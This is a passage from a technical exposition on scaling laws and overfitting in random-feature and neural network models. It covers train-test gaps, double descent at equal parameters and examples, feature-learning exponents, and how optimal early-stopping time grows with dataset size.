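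A narrow model can leave the early regime sooner. When d(t) approaches N, the model runs out of independent directions for fitting, and R₃ falls as R₁ does. If N is smaller than P, this happens before d(t) approaches P, and the training loss levels off above zero. If N is larger than P, the training loss continues towards zero and the gap grows until it equals the test loss. From then on, more data reduces the gap only as fast as it reduces the test loss, at a rate that depends on the task.

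## Predicting the gap late in training: how it depends on the task and the model size

The early law depends on the number of modes a model has learned, and a finite training set limits that number. Each update adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors to the model's effective weights, so with P examples the weights can move in at most P directions. In the random-feature model, the N fixed mixtures similarly limit the weights to N directions. Any part of the target outside the available directions stays in the test loss, however long training continues. Late in training, the gap depends mainly on the size of this remainder, and therefore on the task.

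Bordelon and colleagues calculate how much of each mode remains. After unlimited training, the model has learned an average fraction qₖ of mode k, where

qₖ = λₖr / (1 + λₖr), with r chosen so that Σₖ qₖ = min(N, P)

If data is the tighter limit, the fractions therefore add up to P modes, but they are spread over more than the first P modes. With b = 1.25, P = 1,000 and unlimited width, the model learns 98% of mode 10, half of mode 234 and 14% of mode 1,000. The rest of the total comes from small fractions of thousands of weaker modes. With b = 2, the eigenvalues fall faster, so the cutoff is sharper and the model learns half of mode 637.

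### The limits set by time, data and model size

Suppose mode k's share of the target is k^(−a) and there is no label noise. If only training time is limited, each share decays as exp(−2λₖt), and the test loss is proportional to t^(−(a−1)/b), as explained earlier.

If only data is limited, mode k keeps a fraction 1 − qₖ of its weight, and contributes its share times (1 − qₖ)² to the loss. The condition on r makes r proportional to P^b. Modes well beyond P are almost untouched, and their shares add up to an amount proportional to P^(−(a−1)). For modes well below P, the unlearned fraction is about 1/(λₖr), which is proportional to (k/P)^b, so together they contribute about

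P^(−2b) · Σₖ k^(2b−a), summed up to k ≈ P

When a is less than 2b + 1, the largest terms in this sum are those near k = P, and the total is again proportional to P^(−(a−1)). When a is larger, nearly all of the target is in the first few modes, and the small errors left in those modes dominate. The two cases combine into

test loss ∝ P^(−min(a−1, 2b))

Bordelon and colleagues note that natural data rarely has a > 2b + 1, so the exponent is a − 1 in practice.

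They give the same exponent for model size, with loss scaling as N^(−min(a−1, 2b)) when time and data are unlimited. For very easy tasks, where a exceeds b + 1, this scaling describes only the average prediction over many draws of the random mixtures. A single model also has an error that varies from draw to draw. With unlimited data, the squared error it leaves in mode k is on average the mode's share times 1 − qₖ, rather than (1 − qₖ)², so its loss cannot fall faster than N^(−b).

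Of the exponents for data, model size and time, only the one for time depends on b, because mode k takes a time of about k^b to learn. The table shows the unlearned part of the target, as a percentage of the initial loss, when only one of these resources is limited, for a = 1.5 and b = 1.25.

| Value of the limited resource | Training time t | Dataset size P | Model size N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2% | 16% | 20% |
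| 1,000 | 3.2% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Each tenfold increase in data or model size cuts the remaining loss to about 32% of what it was, while a tenfold increase in training time cuts it to 40%. Halving the loss takes four times as much data or 5.7 times as much training time. With these exponents, doubling the data late in training reduces the loss by only 29%, whereas doubling it early in training halves the gap.

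Bordelon and colleagues simulated the random-feature model with these exponents. As the theory predicts, the final loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.5) when model size was the limit and P^(−0.5) when data was the limit. When more than one resource matters, they approximate the loss as the sum of the separate power laws plus a constant. This approximation is good enough for planning, but it leaves out the strong interaction between the two limits when N is close to P.

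### More parameters than examples

The response functions R₁ (for the data) and R₃ (for the random mixtures) determine what happens to the training loss. Late in training, a residual on a training example equals R₁, taken at zero frequency, times the residual the model would have at that point if it had never trained on it. The equations for R₁ and R₃ contain the same sum, so

P(1 − R₁) = N(1 − R₃)

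If N is larger than P, R₁ falls to zero and R₃ falls to 1 − P/N. With every training residual at zero, the training loss is also zero, and the gap equals the test loss. All the data-limited losses in the table are therefore also gaps.

In simulations with P = 128, Bordelon and colleagues found that wider models approached the data-limited loss faster, but that adding width had diminishing returns. For the exponents they used, the formula gives a limiting loss of about 14% of the initial loss. They also trained transformers of several widths on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Wider models always did better with 100 million tokens and no repetition, but could overfit and do worse with a subsample of 5 million tokens.

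The data-limited loss is larger than the sum of the squared unlearned fractions, because the part of the target that the model cannot learn also causes errors in other modes. The model has to match this part on the training examples, and can do so only by putting wrong weights on those modes. This multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the sum of qₖ² divided by P. For power-law eigenvalues, γ is 1 − 1/b when P is large, so the factor is b.

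Label noise disturbs the fit in the same way. Including it in the same equations gives

final test loss ≈ b · (σ² + Σₖ k^(−a)(1 − qₖ)²)

when N is much larger than P. More data shrinks the sum but not the first term. With b = 2, a model trained until it fits every noisy target ends with a test loss of at least twice the noise variance, even on an enormous dataset. With b = 1.25 the noise costs an extra 25%. For noisy data, then, the final gap approaches bσ² instead of zero, and collecting more examples cannot remove it. Only stopping earlier or regularising can.

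A model only moderately larger than its dataset has a higher final test loss than a very wide one. Solving the equations for finite N, without label noise, gives an extra term s²P/(N − P) in the final test loss, where s² is the loss that a model of size P would have with unlimited data. For P = 1,000, a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, s² is 6.6% of the initial loss. The final test loss is 5.0% of the initial loss for a very wide model, 5.7% for N = 10,000 and 11.5% for N = 2,000. The training loss is zero in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the difference.

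### Fewer parameters than examples

When N is smaller than P, R₃ falls to zero and R₁ falls only to 1 − N/P, so each training residual ends at 1 − N/P times the corresponding residual on unseen data. Squaring gives the relation that Bordelon and colleagues derive:

final training loss = (1 − N/P)² · final test loss

Ordinary least squares gives the same result. In a model with N weights, the part of the target that the features cannot express acts like label noise. If this part and the actual label noise have a combined variance of s², fitting the N weights to P examples gives a training loss of s²(1 − N/P) and a test loss of about s²/(1 − N/P). Dividing one by the other gives the relation. Neither exponent appears in it, and adding label noise doesn't change it, because the noise only increases s², which cancels in the division.

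The table shows the result for three model sizes. The last two columns give percentages of the initial loss for P = 1,000, a = 1.5, b = 1.25 and no label noise.

| N/P | Training loss as a share of test loss | Gap as a share of test loss | Final training loss | Final test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 19% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.7% | 69% |

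Raising N/P from 0.1 to 0.5 more than triples the gap, yet the test loss improves because the larger model can express more of the target. Raising it further to 0.9 nearly quadruples the test loss. Among fully trained models smaller than the dataset, the best size is N = P(a − 1)/a, or a third of P in this example, where the test loss is about 17% and the gap is a little over half of that. A well-chosen model size can therefore still have a large final gap.

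The relation can also be used to estimate N/P from the two losses. If a converged model's training loss is 0.64 times its test loss, then 1 − N/P is 0.8, and the model behaves as if it had one weight for every five examples. This estimate applies only to models trained with squared-error loss, after the losses have stopped changing. For a neural network, it gives an effective number of weights, which can differ greatly from the number of parameters.

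### As many parameters as examples

At N = P, the final test loss in both of the previous cases becomes infinite, because both contain a division by the difference between N and P. Yang and colleagues worked out how a run approaches this limit. They trained the random-feature model by gradient flow on targets without label noise and found a part of the test loss that keeps growing:

growing part ∝ P^(−(a−1+b/2)) · t^(1/2), once t is larger than about P^b

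The square root comes from the sample eigenvalues near zero. When N = P, the number of eigenvalues below a small value μ is proportional to √μ, so there are always some directions that the data barely determines. The part of the target that the model cannot express acts as noise, and fitting noise in a direction with eigenvalue μ adds an error proportional to 1/μ, as in the formula from Advani and Saxe. By time t, the model has fitted the directions with eigenvalues above about 1/t, and their errors add up to a total proportional to √t.

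This argument also gives the constant, which matches the one derived by Yang and colleagues. The growing part is about 0.66·s²·√(t/r), where s² is again the loss of a model of this size with unlimited data, and r is the number in the formula for qₖ. For P = 1,000, a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, s² is 6.6% of the initial loss and r is about 915. The growing part is then about 11% of the initial loss at t = P^b ≈ 5,600. By 100 times that t, it reaches about 108%, so the trained model predicts worse than an untrained one. The training loss falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√t, so the gap again approaches the full test loss.

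The formula requires b > 1 and 1 < a < b + 1. The first condition keeps the sum of the eigenvalues finite, and the second makes the unlearned remainder shrink as P^(−(a−1)). The result also assumes that the low-frequency approximation used by Yang and colleagues stays uniformly accurate as P grows, which they do not prove for the full equations. Their simulations at N = P do show the late rise, and the theoretical curves follow it.

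Label noise adds a growing term of the same form, proportional to σ²·P^(−b/2)·t^(1/2). This term is about σ²P^(a−1) times the noiseless part, because more data shrinks the unlearned remainder but not the noise. With a large enough dataset, even weak label noise therefore causes most of the gap's growth.

If N differs from P, the test loss eventually stops growing, because the smallest eigenvalues are some distance from zero and the model finishes fitting those directions. In the example above, the test loss levels off at 69% of its initial value when N = 0.9P and at about 71% when N = 1.1P. So the test loss can also grow when N and P differ, but it grows without limit only when they are equal.

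Bodin and Macris, in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, had already calculated the whole course of training for a related model, a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer. Near N = P, the test error first dips and then rises to a sharp peak. In one of their examples, stopping at any time between 1 and 10, in their units, gave a lower test error than training to the end. Their calculation assumes that certain random quantities settle to their averages in large systems, and their simulations support it. Similarly, Bordelon and colleagues found that for features of equal strength, with no label noise and fewer examples than features, the final test loss rose and fell again as N increased, but the loss at the best stopping time fell steadily. Averaging several independently trained models also reduces the growth in test error at N = P, as the section on regularisation and ensembles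 explains.

It is hard to tell whether a given neural network is near this threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that applying their theory quantitatively to language models would require a way to convert transformer parameters and tokens into the N and P of the random-feature model. Without such a conversion, comparing a network's parameter count with its number of training tokens doesn't reliably show how close it is to the threshold.

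### Estimating the exponents from a real network

To use these limits, we need a and b for the features of an actual network. Bordelon and colleagues obtained them from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one input changes the output on another. Its value for two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to all the parameters. In the linearised network, this kernel stays fixed during training.

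The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose n inputs and compute the kernel for every pair of them, using the network at initialisation. This gives an n × n matrix.
2. Divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
3. Plot the eigenvalues against their rank k on logarithmic axes. The slope of the straight part is −b.
4. Project the targets onto the eigenvectors. The squared projection on the k-th eigenvector, divided by the sum of all the squared targets, is mode k's share. Plot the total share of all modes beyond k on logarithmic axes. The slope is −(a − 1).

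Bordelon and colleagues did this for residual convolutional networks of several widths, on the task of telling animals from objects in CIFAR-5M. The eigenvalues fell as k^(−2.0) and the unexplained share of the task as k^(−0.15), which gives the values quoted earlier, b = 2.0 and a = 1.15. The predicted loss then falls as t^(−0.075) when training time limits it and as P^(−0.15) when data limits it. Late in training, doubling the data would reduce the test loss by only 10%, and halving the loss would take about 100 times as much data.

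That last figure depends heavily on the measured slope. If the unexplained share fell as k^(−0.10), halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 32 times for k^(−0.20), so the choice of fitting range matters. A matrix built from n inputs has only n eigenvectors, and together they explain all n targets, so the unexplained share must drop to zero at k = n. Including ranks close to n therefore makes the slope look too steep and the task too easy. A fit is more trustworthy if it uses only ranks well below n and changes little when n doubles.

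Bordelon and colleagues used the two exponents to predict how the loss of the linearised networks would fall with total compute, the product of N and t, when both are chosen well. The predicted exponent, (a − 1)/(1 + b) = 0.05, agreed closely with their loss curves. This supports the limits for time and model size, but does not test the limit for data.

### What changes when a network learns its features

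Networks that learn their features improve faster than these exponents predict. Bordelon and colleagues tracked the kernel while training the networks for 64 epochs. Its spectrum flattened quickly, from b = 2.0 to about 1.4, and then changed little, but the strongest mode kept capturing more of the task. Even the loss predicted from the trained network's kernel exponents fell more slowly than the actual loss, so no single snapshot of the kernel explained the whole run.

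Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the random-feature model to include such changes. Their model also trains the mixtures, at a speed set by a parameter γ. Setting γ = 0 gives the original model. Training can reweight and recombine the N initial mixtures but cannot create features outside their span.

The effect depends on β = (a − 1)/b, the exponent for training time when the features are fixed. Suppose that with learned features the loss falls as t^(−χ). For hard tasks, those with β below 1, the kernel keeps growing during training, in proportion to t^(1−χ). By time t, the accumulated progress is then proportional to t^(2−χ) instead of t. Replacing t by t^(2−χ) in the fixed-feature law gives a loss proportional to t^(−β(2−χ)), and this must agree with the assumed t^(−χ). So

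χ = β(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2β/(1 + β)

For β above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent stays at β, although feature learning can still lower the loss. With a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.40 to 0.57. For very hard tasks, it nearly doubles the exponent. With the CIFAR-5M values, the exponent rises from 0.075 to 0.14, so training ten times as long removes 27% of the remaining loss instead of 16%.

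Experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks mostly support the new exponent. It matched the loss curves of four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle, where the choice of target and activation function sets β. It also matched those of a convolutional network trained on an enlarged version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss followed the prediction at first and later fell faster. For a small transformer trained on web text, the exponent fitted reasonably well early in training, even though the theory assumes squared error and the transformer used the usual language-model loss.

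The exponent for model size doesn't change, because a model with N initial mixtures can represent only about N modes of the target, however it recombines the mixtures. The loss at the end of training is therefore still proportional to N^(−(a−1)) for hard tasks.

Feature learning also leaves the exponent for data unchanged in this model, for a similar reason. Suppose N is larger than P and the output weights start at zero. Every update, including those to the mixtures, moves the effective weights within the same P directions available with fixed features. Only one point in that P-dimensional space fits all P targets. If the training loss reaches zero, the model therefore ends at the same function, with the same test loss, for every value of γ, although feature learning changes how quickly it gets there.

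A network that learns its features thus reaches the limit set by its data sooner. With fixed features, the time-limited loss falls to the data-limited loss at a time proportional to P^b. On hard tasks, learning the features changes this time to one proportional to P^((a+b−1)/2). For the values of a and b in CIFAR-5M, the exponent of P drops from 2.0 to about 1.1.

Real networks can create features outside the span of their initial ones, and the faster improvement on CIFAR-5M suggests that they do. If so, the exponents for N and P need not match the initial kernel. The image experiments used fresh data throughout, so they don't test the exponent for P. Yang and colleagues measured one directly for language models by training an 85-million-parameter transformer on ten datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens and recording the lowest validation loss of each run. These losses, minus a fitted floor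 of 1.25, fell as P^(−0.17). This is a slow power law in P for networks that learn their features, but it applies at the best stopping point rather than the end of training, and the exponent depends on the value of the floor. To measure the late exponent for a particular training job, one can train the same model on several subsets of the data and record the test loss both at its minimum and at the end.

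## Estimating when overfitting begins and how much more data delays it

More data delays overfitting because it makes weaker modes worth learning, and gradient descent learns weaker modes later. Suppose mode k's share of the target is k^(−a) and its eigenvalue is k^(−b). Learning the mode completely removes its share from the test loss. It also fits the label noise in that direction, which adds about σ²/P. The model gains from the mode only if k^(−a) is larger than σ²/P, so the worthwhile modes are those with k below about (P/σ²)^(1/a). Mode k takes a time of about k^b to learn, so the model finishes with the last worthwhile mode at about

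t ≈ (P/σ²)^(b/a)

After that, it mostly fits chance patterns in the training sample. With a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, doubling P multiplies the number of worthwhile modes by 1.59, and the last worthwhile mode takes 1.78 times as long to learn.

The length of the delay depends on how many more modes the extra data determines and how much more slowly the model learns them. Doubling the data can delay overfitting by anything from a few percent to a factor of four, depending on the spectrum, the noise and the size of the model.

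### A flat spectrum

If all eigenvalues are equal, extra data cannot push training into slower modes, because there are none. What remains is a small effect that the linear model of Advani and Saxe shows exactly. In its test-loss formula, given earlier, each direction with sample eigenvalue μ has a falling term for unlearned signal and a rising term for fitted noise. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

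μs·exp(−μt) = (σ²/P)·(1 − exp(−μt)), so t = (1/μ)·log(1 + μsP/σ²)

When P is much larger than N, all the sample eigenvalues are close to 1. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the predictable part of the target divided by σ². With N weights of variance s, S is Ns/σ², and the optimal stopping time becomes

t ≈ log(1 + S·P/N)

Doubling the data adds at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 to this time. For S = 5, going from P = 100N to P = 200N increases it by 11%, from 6.2 to 6.9. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, that means 11% more steps but 44% fewer epochs.

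Advani and Saxe derive the same expression for each mode, but they sum the gradient over examples instead of averaging it, so multiplying their time by P/N gives the t used here. In their units, which can mislead, the optimal stopping time falls as the dataset grows, because each pass through a larger dataset moves the weights further.

When P is much smaller than N, the sample has only P nonzero eigenvalues, all close to N/P. The same formula then gives t ≈ (P/N)·log(1 + S), so the optimal stopping time is proportional to P and the best number of epochs stays the same. To check how this time depends on the noise, Advani and Saxe minimised their full test-loss formula numerically for P = N/20 and found that the optimum followed log(1 + S) as they varied S. Growth in proportion to P also appears in diffusion models, which the next section covers.

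Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, proved bounds on the optimal stopping time that cover both cases. For a large system with P = 100N and S = 5, the estimate of 6.2 lies between their bounds of 5.0 and 7.9. They also treat a model that sees only some of the features that determine the target. The unseen features act as extra noise, and when their number is large compared with both P and N, the optimal stopping time is again proportional to P.

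Their experiments used a small fully connected network on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 20% of the labels corrupted. Test error took longer to first reach its minimum with more training images on all three datasets, with time measured as learning rate times steps. It reached the minimum sooner in wider networks. The theory predicts this effect of width for models that already have more features than the target needs. In a separate test with ten informative features, the optimal stopping time rose with width until the network had about ten hidden units, then fell.

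### A power-law spectrum with label noise

With a power-law spectrum, the delay is a power of P instead of a logarithm. The rough argument about worthwhile modes gives the right power, but it treats each mode as either learned or not. A smoother version adds the two parts of the test loss that change during training:

test loss − σ² ≈ A·t^(−(a−1)/b) + (Bσ²/P)·t^(1/b)

The first term is the signal that the model has not learned. The second is the rise due to fitted noise, which is proportional to the number of modes learned, d(t). The constants A and B depend only on the exponents. Setting the derivative to zero gives

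t^(a/b) = (a − 1)·(A/B)·P/σ², so t ∝ (P/σ²)^(b/a)

At this time, the fitted noise adds a − 1 times as much to the test loss as the unlearned signal does.

With a = 1.5, b = 1.25, P = 100,000 and label noise with the same variance as the signal, the optimal stopping time is about 4,100. At that time, the unlearned signal is 1.8% of the initial signal loss, and fitted noise adds another 0.9%. Doubling P to 200,000 raises the optimal stopping time to about 7,300 and makes both contributions 21% smaller. In general, the excess of test loss over σ² at the optimal stopping time falls as P^(−(a−1)/a), more slowly than the P^(−(a−1)) for noiseless data.

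The optimal stopping time depends on the dataset size P and the noise variance σ² only through the ratio P/σ², so halving the noise variance delays it exactly as much as doubling the dataset. If adding examples with poorer labels doubles both P and σ², the optimal stopping time doesn't change.

By the early law, the onset time grows as P^b, which is faster than P^(b/a) because a is larger than 1. In the example, the gap at the optimal stopping time is about 7% of the loss for P = 100,000, but only about 3.5% for P = 800,000. A gap threshold that stops training at the right time on a small dataset is therefore too large for a big one.

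### A power-law spectrum without label noise

Without label noise, every mode that the sample determines is worth learning. The sample determines about P modes, the data limit described in the previous section, and the slowest of these takes a time of about

t ≈ P^b

The task exponent cancels. A model much larger than its dataset stops improving around this time, while a model with N = P begins to get worse. So P^b marks the end of useful training, and a large model's test loss may have no clear minimum.

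The table shows how doubling P changes the characteristic time in each case, using a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 where the exponents matter. The epochs column assumes a constant learning rate and batch size.

| Setting | Time grows as | Training time multiplied by | Epochs multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spectrum with noise, P much smaller than N | P | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Flat spectrum with noise, P from 100N to 200N, S = 5 | log(1 + S·P/N) | 1.11 | 0.56 |
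| Power-law spectrum with noise | P^(b/a) | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| Power-law spectrum without noise | P^b | 2.38 | 1.19 |

With the exponents that Bordelon and colleagues measured on a linearised image network (a ≈ 1.15 and b = 2.0), the last two rows would be 3.3 and 4.0 in training time, and 1.7 and 2.0 in epochs. Whether more data raises or lowers the best number of epochs therefore depends on the task. With noisy labels, that number rises with P when b is larger than a, and falls when b is smaller.

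### Comparison with proven stopping times

Statisticians derived stopping times for kernel gradient descent well before the current interest in scaling laws. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, compare two runs that start from the same point. One follows the true loss and the other follows the loss on the sample. The first run's distance from the target shrinks with time and the distance between the two runs grows, so there is a best moment to stop. They prove an upper bound on the error for a stopping time that, translated into the exponents used here, grows as

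P^(b/(a − 1 + 2b))

For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 the power is 0.42, so doubling the data delays the optimum by a factor of 1.33. The balance above gives a power of 0.83 and a factor of 1.78. The difference comes from the treatment of noise. The bound from Yao and colleagues holds for any rate of eigenvalue decay, so it has to allow the squared error from the sample to grow as t²/P. With power-law eigenvalues this error grows only as t^(1/b)/P, so it takes longer to matter. Yao and colleagues call their convergence rates suboptimal.

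Their result does support measuring time as accumulated learning rate. They allow the learning rate to decay as a power of the step count. With faster decay, training takes more steps to reach the stopping point, but the accumulated learning rate at that point still grows as the same power of P.

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, use the eigenvalues and recover the sharper law. Their rule, rewritten in the present notation, continues training as long as

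(σ²/P)·Σᵢ min(1, μᵢt) ≤ 1/(4e²t)

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the training inputs, divided by P. The sum on the left is a crude count of the modes learned, so the left side estimates the fitted noise. The right side is proportional to an upper bound on the signal not yet learned. For eigenvalues that fall as k^(−b), the rule stops at a time that grows as (P/σ²)^(b/(b+1)). Their assumption about the target, that the sum of its squared ideal weights is at most 1, requires a to be larger than b + 1. At that boundary b/a equals b/(b + 1), so the two results agree. *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) describes the resulting stopping time as "sharp" for estimating a function.

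Raskutti and colleagues tested the rule on a V-shaped function with a kernel with exponent b = 2, using 10 to 300 examples and 10,000 simulated datasets of each size. The squared error at the stopping time fell as P^(−2/3), as their theory predicts. With more than 50 examples, the rule did better than holding out half the data to choose the stopping time. The simulations did not test how the best stopping time grows with P. Using the rule also requires knowing the noise variance and a class of functions that contains the target, which limits its use for neural networks.

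Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018) measured the best stopping time directly in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*. They trained on one random example at a time and averaged the weights over the run. For problems with b larger than a, which they call hard, they prove that, under conditions on the features, a number of steps proportional to P^(b/a) gives the best possible error rate. In simulations with a = 2 and 100 to 1,000 examples, the step with the lowest test error grew very nearly as predicted, as P^1.25 for b = 2.5 and P^1.5 for b = 3. Each data point is an average of 100 repetitions.

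When b is smaller than a, the best number of steps in their simulations grew in proportion to P rather than P^(b/a), because a run of fewer than P steps would leave some of the data unused. It is better to complete one epoch at a lower learning rate. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues quote a result from earlier work that the best learning rate for a single pass is proportional to P^((b−a)/a). Multiplying this by P steps gives an accumulated learning rate that is consistent with the P^(b/a) law.

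They also fitted a linear model to MNIST and found that the best number of epochs rose with the number of images. Their estimates of the exponents correspond to a ≈ 1.6 and b = 1.7. With those values, doubling the data should increase the best number of epochs by only about 4%, so this example is close to the border between the two kinds of problem.

Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, provides another check. The penalty suppresses modes with eigenvalues below it, much as stopping at time t leaves modes with eigenvalues below 1/t unlearned. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) find in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* that, except on very easy tasks, the best penalty for noisy data with power-law eigenvalues falls as P^(−b/a), so the corresponding training time grows as P^(b/a). *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay*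 (2024) derives the error curves, with their constants, for the broader family of methods that filter the sample's eigenvalues, which includes ridge regression and gradient flow. With these curves, one can calculate the effect of the noise level instead of bounding it.

How the optimal stopping time scales with the number of examples depends on whether the gradient is a sum over examples or an average, so anyone comparing stopping times from different papers has to check which one each paper uses. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) balances unlearned signal against accumulated random fluctuations and reports that the optimal stopping time does not depend on the number of examples. But time is multiplied by 2P in its formulas, so the optimal stopping time is proportional to P when converted to the t used here. This is the P^(b/a) law for a = b, the case that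 the paper's formulas describe.

### What can make these estimates wrong

#### Uncertain exponents

How fast the stopping time grows depends on a and b, and small errors in them matter more when P changes a lot. If b/a is 1.0 instead of 0.83, ten times as much data delays the optimum by a factor of 10 instead of 6.8. Feature learning adds uncertainty because it makes training reach the data limit sooner on hard tasks. With the exponents from the linearised image network, doubling the data would multiply the time to reach that limit by 2.1 instead of 4. A spectrum measured at initialisation is therefore a poor basis for predicting the stopping time, and it is safer to measure the delay directly.

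#### A noise level that starts to matter

Noise in the targets does not affect every dataset size equally. With few examples, the error from modes that the sample cannot determine is larger than the error from noise, so noisy data behaves as if it were noiseless and the relevant time grows as P^b. With more examples, the noise takes over and the growth slows to P^(b/a). Cui and colleagues locate the end of the first regime at about

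P ≈ (1/σ²)^(1/(a−1))

where σ² is relative to the strongest mode's share of the target. For a = 1.5, noise of 1% puts the change near 10,000 examples, and noise of 0.1% puts it near a million. These are orders of magnitude only. On harder tasks the change can come so late that no realistic dataset reaches it: for a = 1.15, even 10% noise puts it at several million examples. Cui and colleagues observed the change from one rate to the other in experiments on real data too, though they measured the error and not the stopping time.

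Extrapolating across the change can overestimate the delay. With a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, someone who measured P^1.25 on small subsets would expect ten times as much data to delay overfitting by a factor of 18. If noise dominated over that whole range, the factor would be 6.8, and the planned run would be 2.6 times too long.

#### A model about as large as its dataset

The logarithmic law for flat spectra assumes that all sample eigenvalues are close to 1, which requires a lot of data. Even at P = 10N they range from 0.47 to 1.73, and at P = N they extend down to zero. A direction with a small eigenvalue takes a long time to learn, and whether training long enough to learn it lowers the test loss depends on the noise. The table compares the logarithmic law with the time that minimises the full test-loss formula of Advani and Saxe for a large system.

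| P/N | Logarithmic law, S = 5 | Full formula, S = 5 | Logarithmic law, S = 100 | Full formula, S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 60 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 27 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 11 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 10 |

With S = 5, more data still delays the optimum, but going from P = 10N to P = 20N delays it by only about 4%, compared with 17% under the logarithmic law. With S = 100, more data makes the optimum come earlier. The targets are then clean enough that learning even the slow directions helps, so the optimal training time at P = N is long. Extra data removes the smallest eigenvalues, which shortens the training needed. Advani and Saxe also found numerically that, for S = 100, the optimal training time is longest near P = N.

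More data generally delays overfitting, but when the data is clean and the model is about as large as the dataset, more data can make the optimal stopping time earlier. The test loss at that stopping time still improves.

If the initial weights are random with variance s₀ instead of zero, s + s₀ replaces s in the formula for the stopping time. Larger initial weights therefore delay the optimum without any benefit, because training has to undo them before the model can predict well.

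### Measuring the delay on subsets

All three problems argue for measuring the delay on the actual training job. Two or three smaller runs are usually enough for a useful estimate:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each twice as large as the last. Keep the same source, so that the noise level stays the same, and use one validation set for all of them.
2. Train the same model on each subset, with the same initialisation scale, learning rate and batch size. A constant learning rate is easiest, because a decaying schedule can place the minimum near its own end.
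3. Continue each run until the validation loss has clearly passed its minimum, or has stopped improving. Record the onset time for a fixed gap, such as 10% of the loss, and separately the optimal stopping time.
4. Repeat at least one subset size with a different random draw and different starting weights. The spread of the results gives the relative error ε of a single measured time.
5. Plot the logarithm of each time against the logarithm of P and fit a straight line. Its slope g is the growth exponent, so a dataset m times as large multiplies the time by m^g.
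6. Use the smaller subsets to predict the result for the largest one before extrapolating further.

Theory predicts a slope of b for the onset time and b/a for the optimal stopping time, so the two need separate fits. Dividing the first slope by the second gives a rough estimate of a, at least when label noise is strong enough to matter.

If the slope falls from one pair of sizes to the next, the runs may be crossing into the range where noise dominates. The slope between the two largest subsets is then the better one to extrapolate from, though it may still predict too long a run. If the optimal stopping time gets earlier with more data, the model may be close to the size where it has as many effective parameters as examples, and no power law fitted to those runs should be trusted.

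#### How large the error is

With three subsets, each twice as large as the last, and a 10% standard error in each measured time, ordinary error propagation gives a standard error of 15% in the predicted time for a dataset twice as large as the largest subset, 22% for one four times as large, and 31% for one ten times as large. These errors are proportional to the measurement error. Spacing the subsets by factors of four instead of two cuts the error at four times the largest subset from 22% to 15%, but increases the risk that the smallest run is in a different regime from the others.

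Yang and colleagues made such a fit for the language-model runs described earlier, which used ten datasets and a constant learning rate. The best number of epochs fell from about 14 on the smallest dataset to 9 on the largest, which they fitted as P^(−0.158). The best number of steps therefore grew as P^0.84, so doubling the data delayed the optimum by a factor of 1.8. The exponent 0.84 is close to b/a for a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, but this does not test the theory, because the transformer's own exponents are unknown.

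Extrapolating from 100 million to a billion tokens gives about 6 epochs before overfitting begins. The fit's R² of 0.917 implies a standard error of about 0.017 on the exponent and an error of roughly 5% on the extrapolated trend. The 5% error assumes that the power law continues. If the exponent for steps dropped from 0.84 to 0.7 beyond 100 million tokens, the estimate would be 4.5 epochs, a much larger change than the statistical error. A report of such a prediction should give both the statistical error and the estimate with the lower exponent.

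The prediction also holds only for the same model. Training on 100 million tokens, Yang and colleagues found that the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as they increased the model from 11 million to 680 million parameters, roughly in proportion to N^(−0.31), where N is the number of parameters. At that rate, doubling both the model size and the data would make the best number of epochs about 20% lower than doubling the data alone.

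Stopping somewhat too early or too late raises the test loss only slightly, because the loss is flat near its minimum. For noisy data with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, missing the optimal stopping time by 25% increases the part of the test loss above σ² by about 1%. Stopping at half the optimal time increases it by 7%, and stopping at twice the optimal time by 9%. The flatness also makes the minimum hard to locate, so ε is often larger for the optimal stopping time than for the onset time, when the gap is still growing steadily.

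## Testing the prediction on neural networks: diffusion models and two-layer networks

The delay laws in the previous section come mostly from models with fixed features. Experiments with image generators test these laws on real neural networks, and an analysis of two-layer networks extends them to a model that learns its own features.

### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, the network sees an image with random noise added and predicts the noise, with squared error as the loss. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. For a noisy image y, the prediction with the lowest possible training loss amounts to this guess at the clean image:

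guess(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y)·xᵢ, with wᵢ(y) proportional to exp(−|y − c·xᵢ|²/(2Δ))

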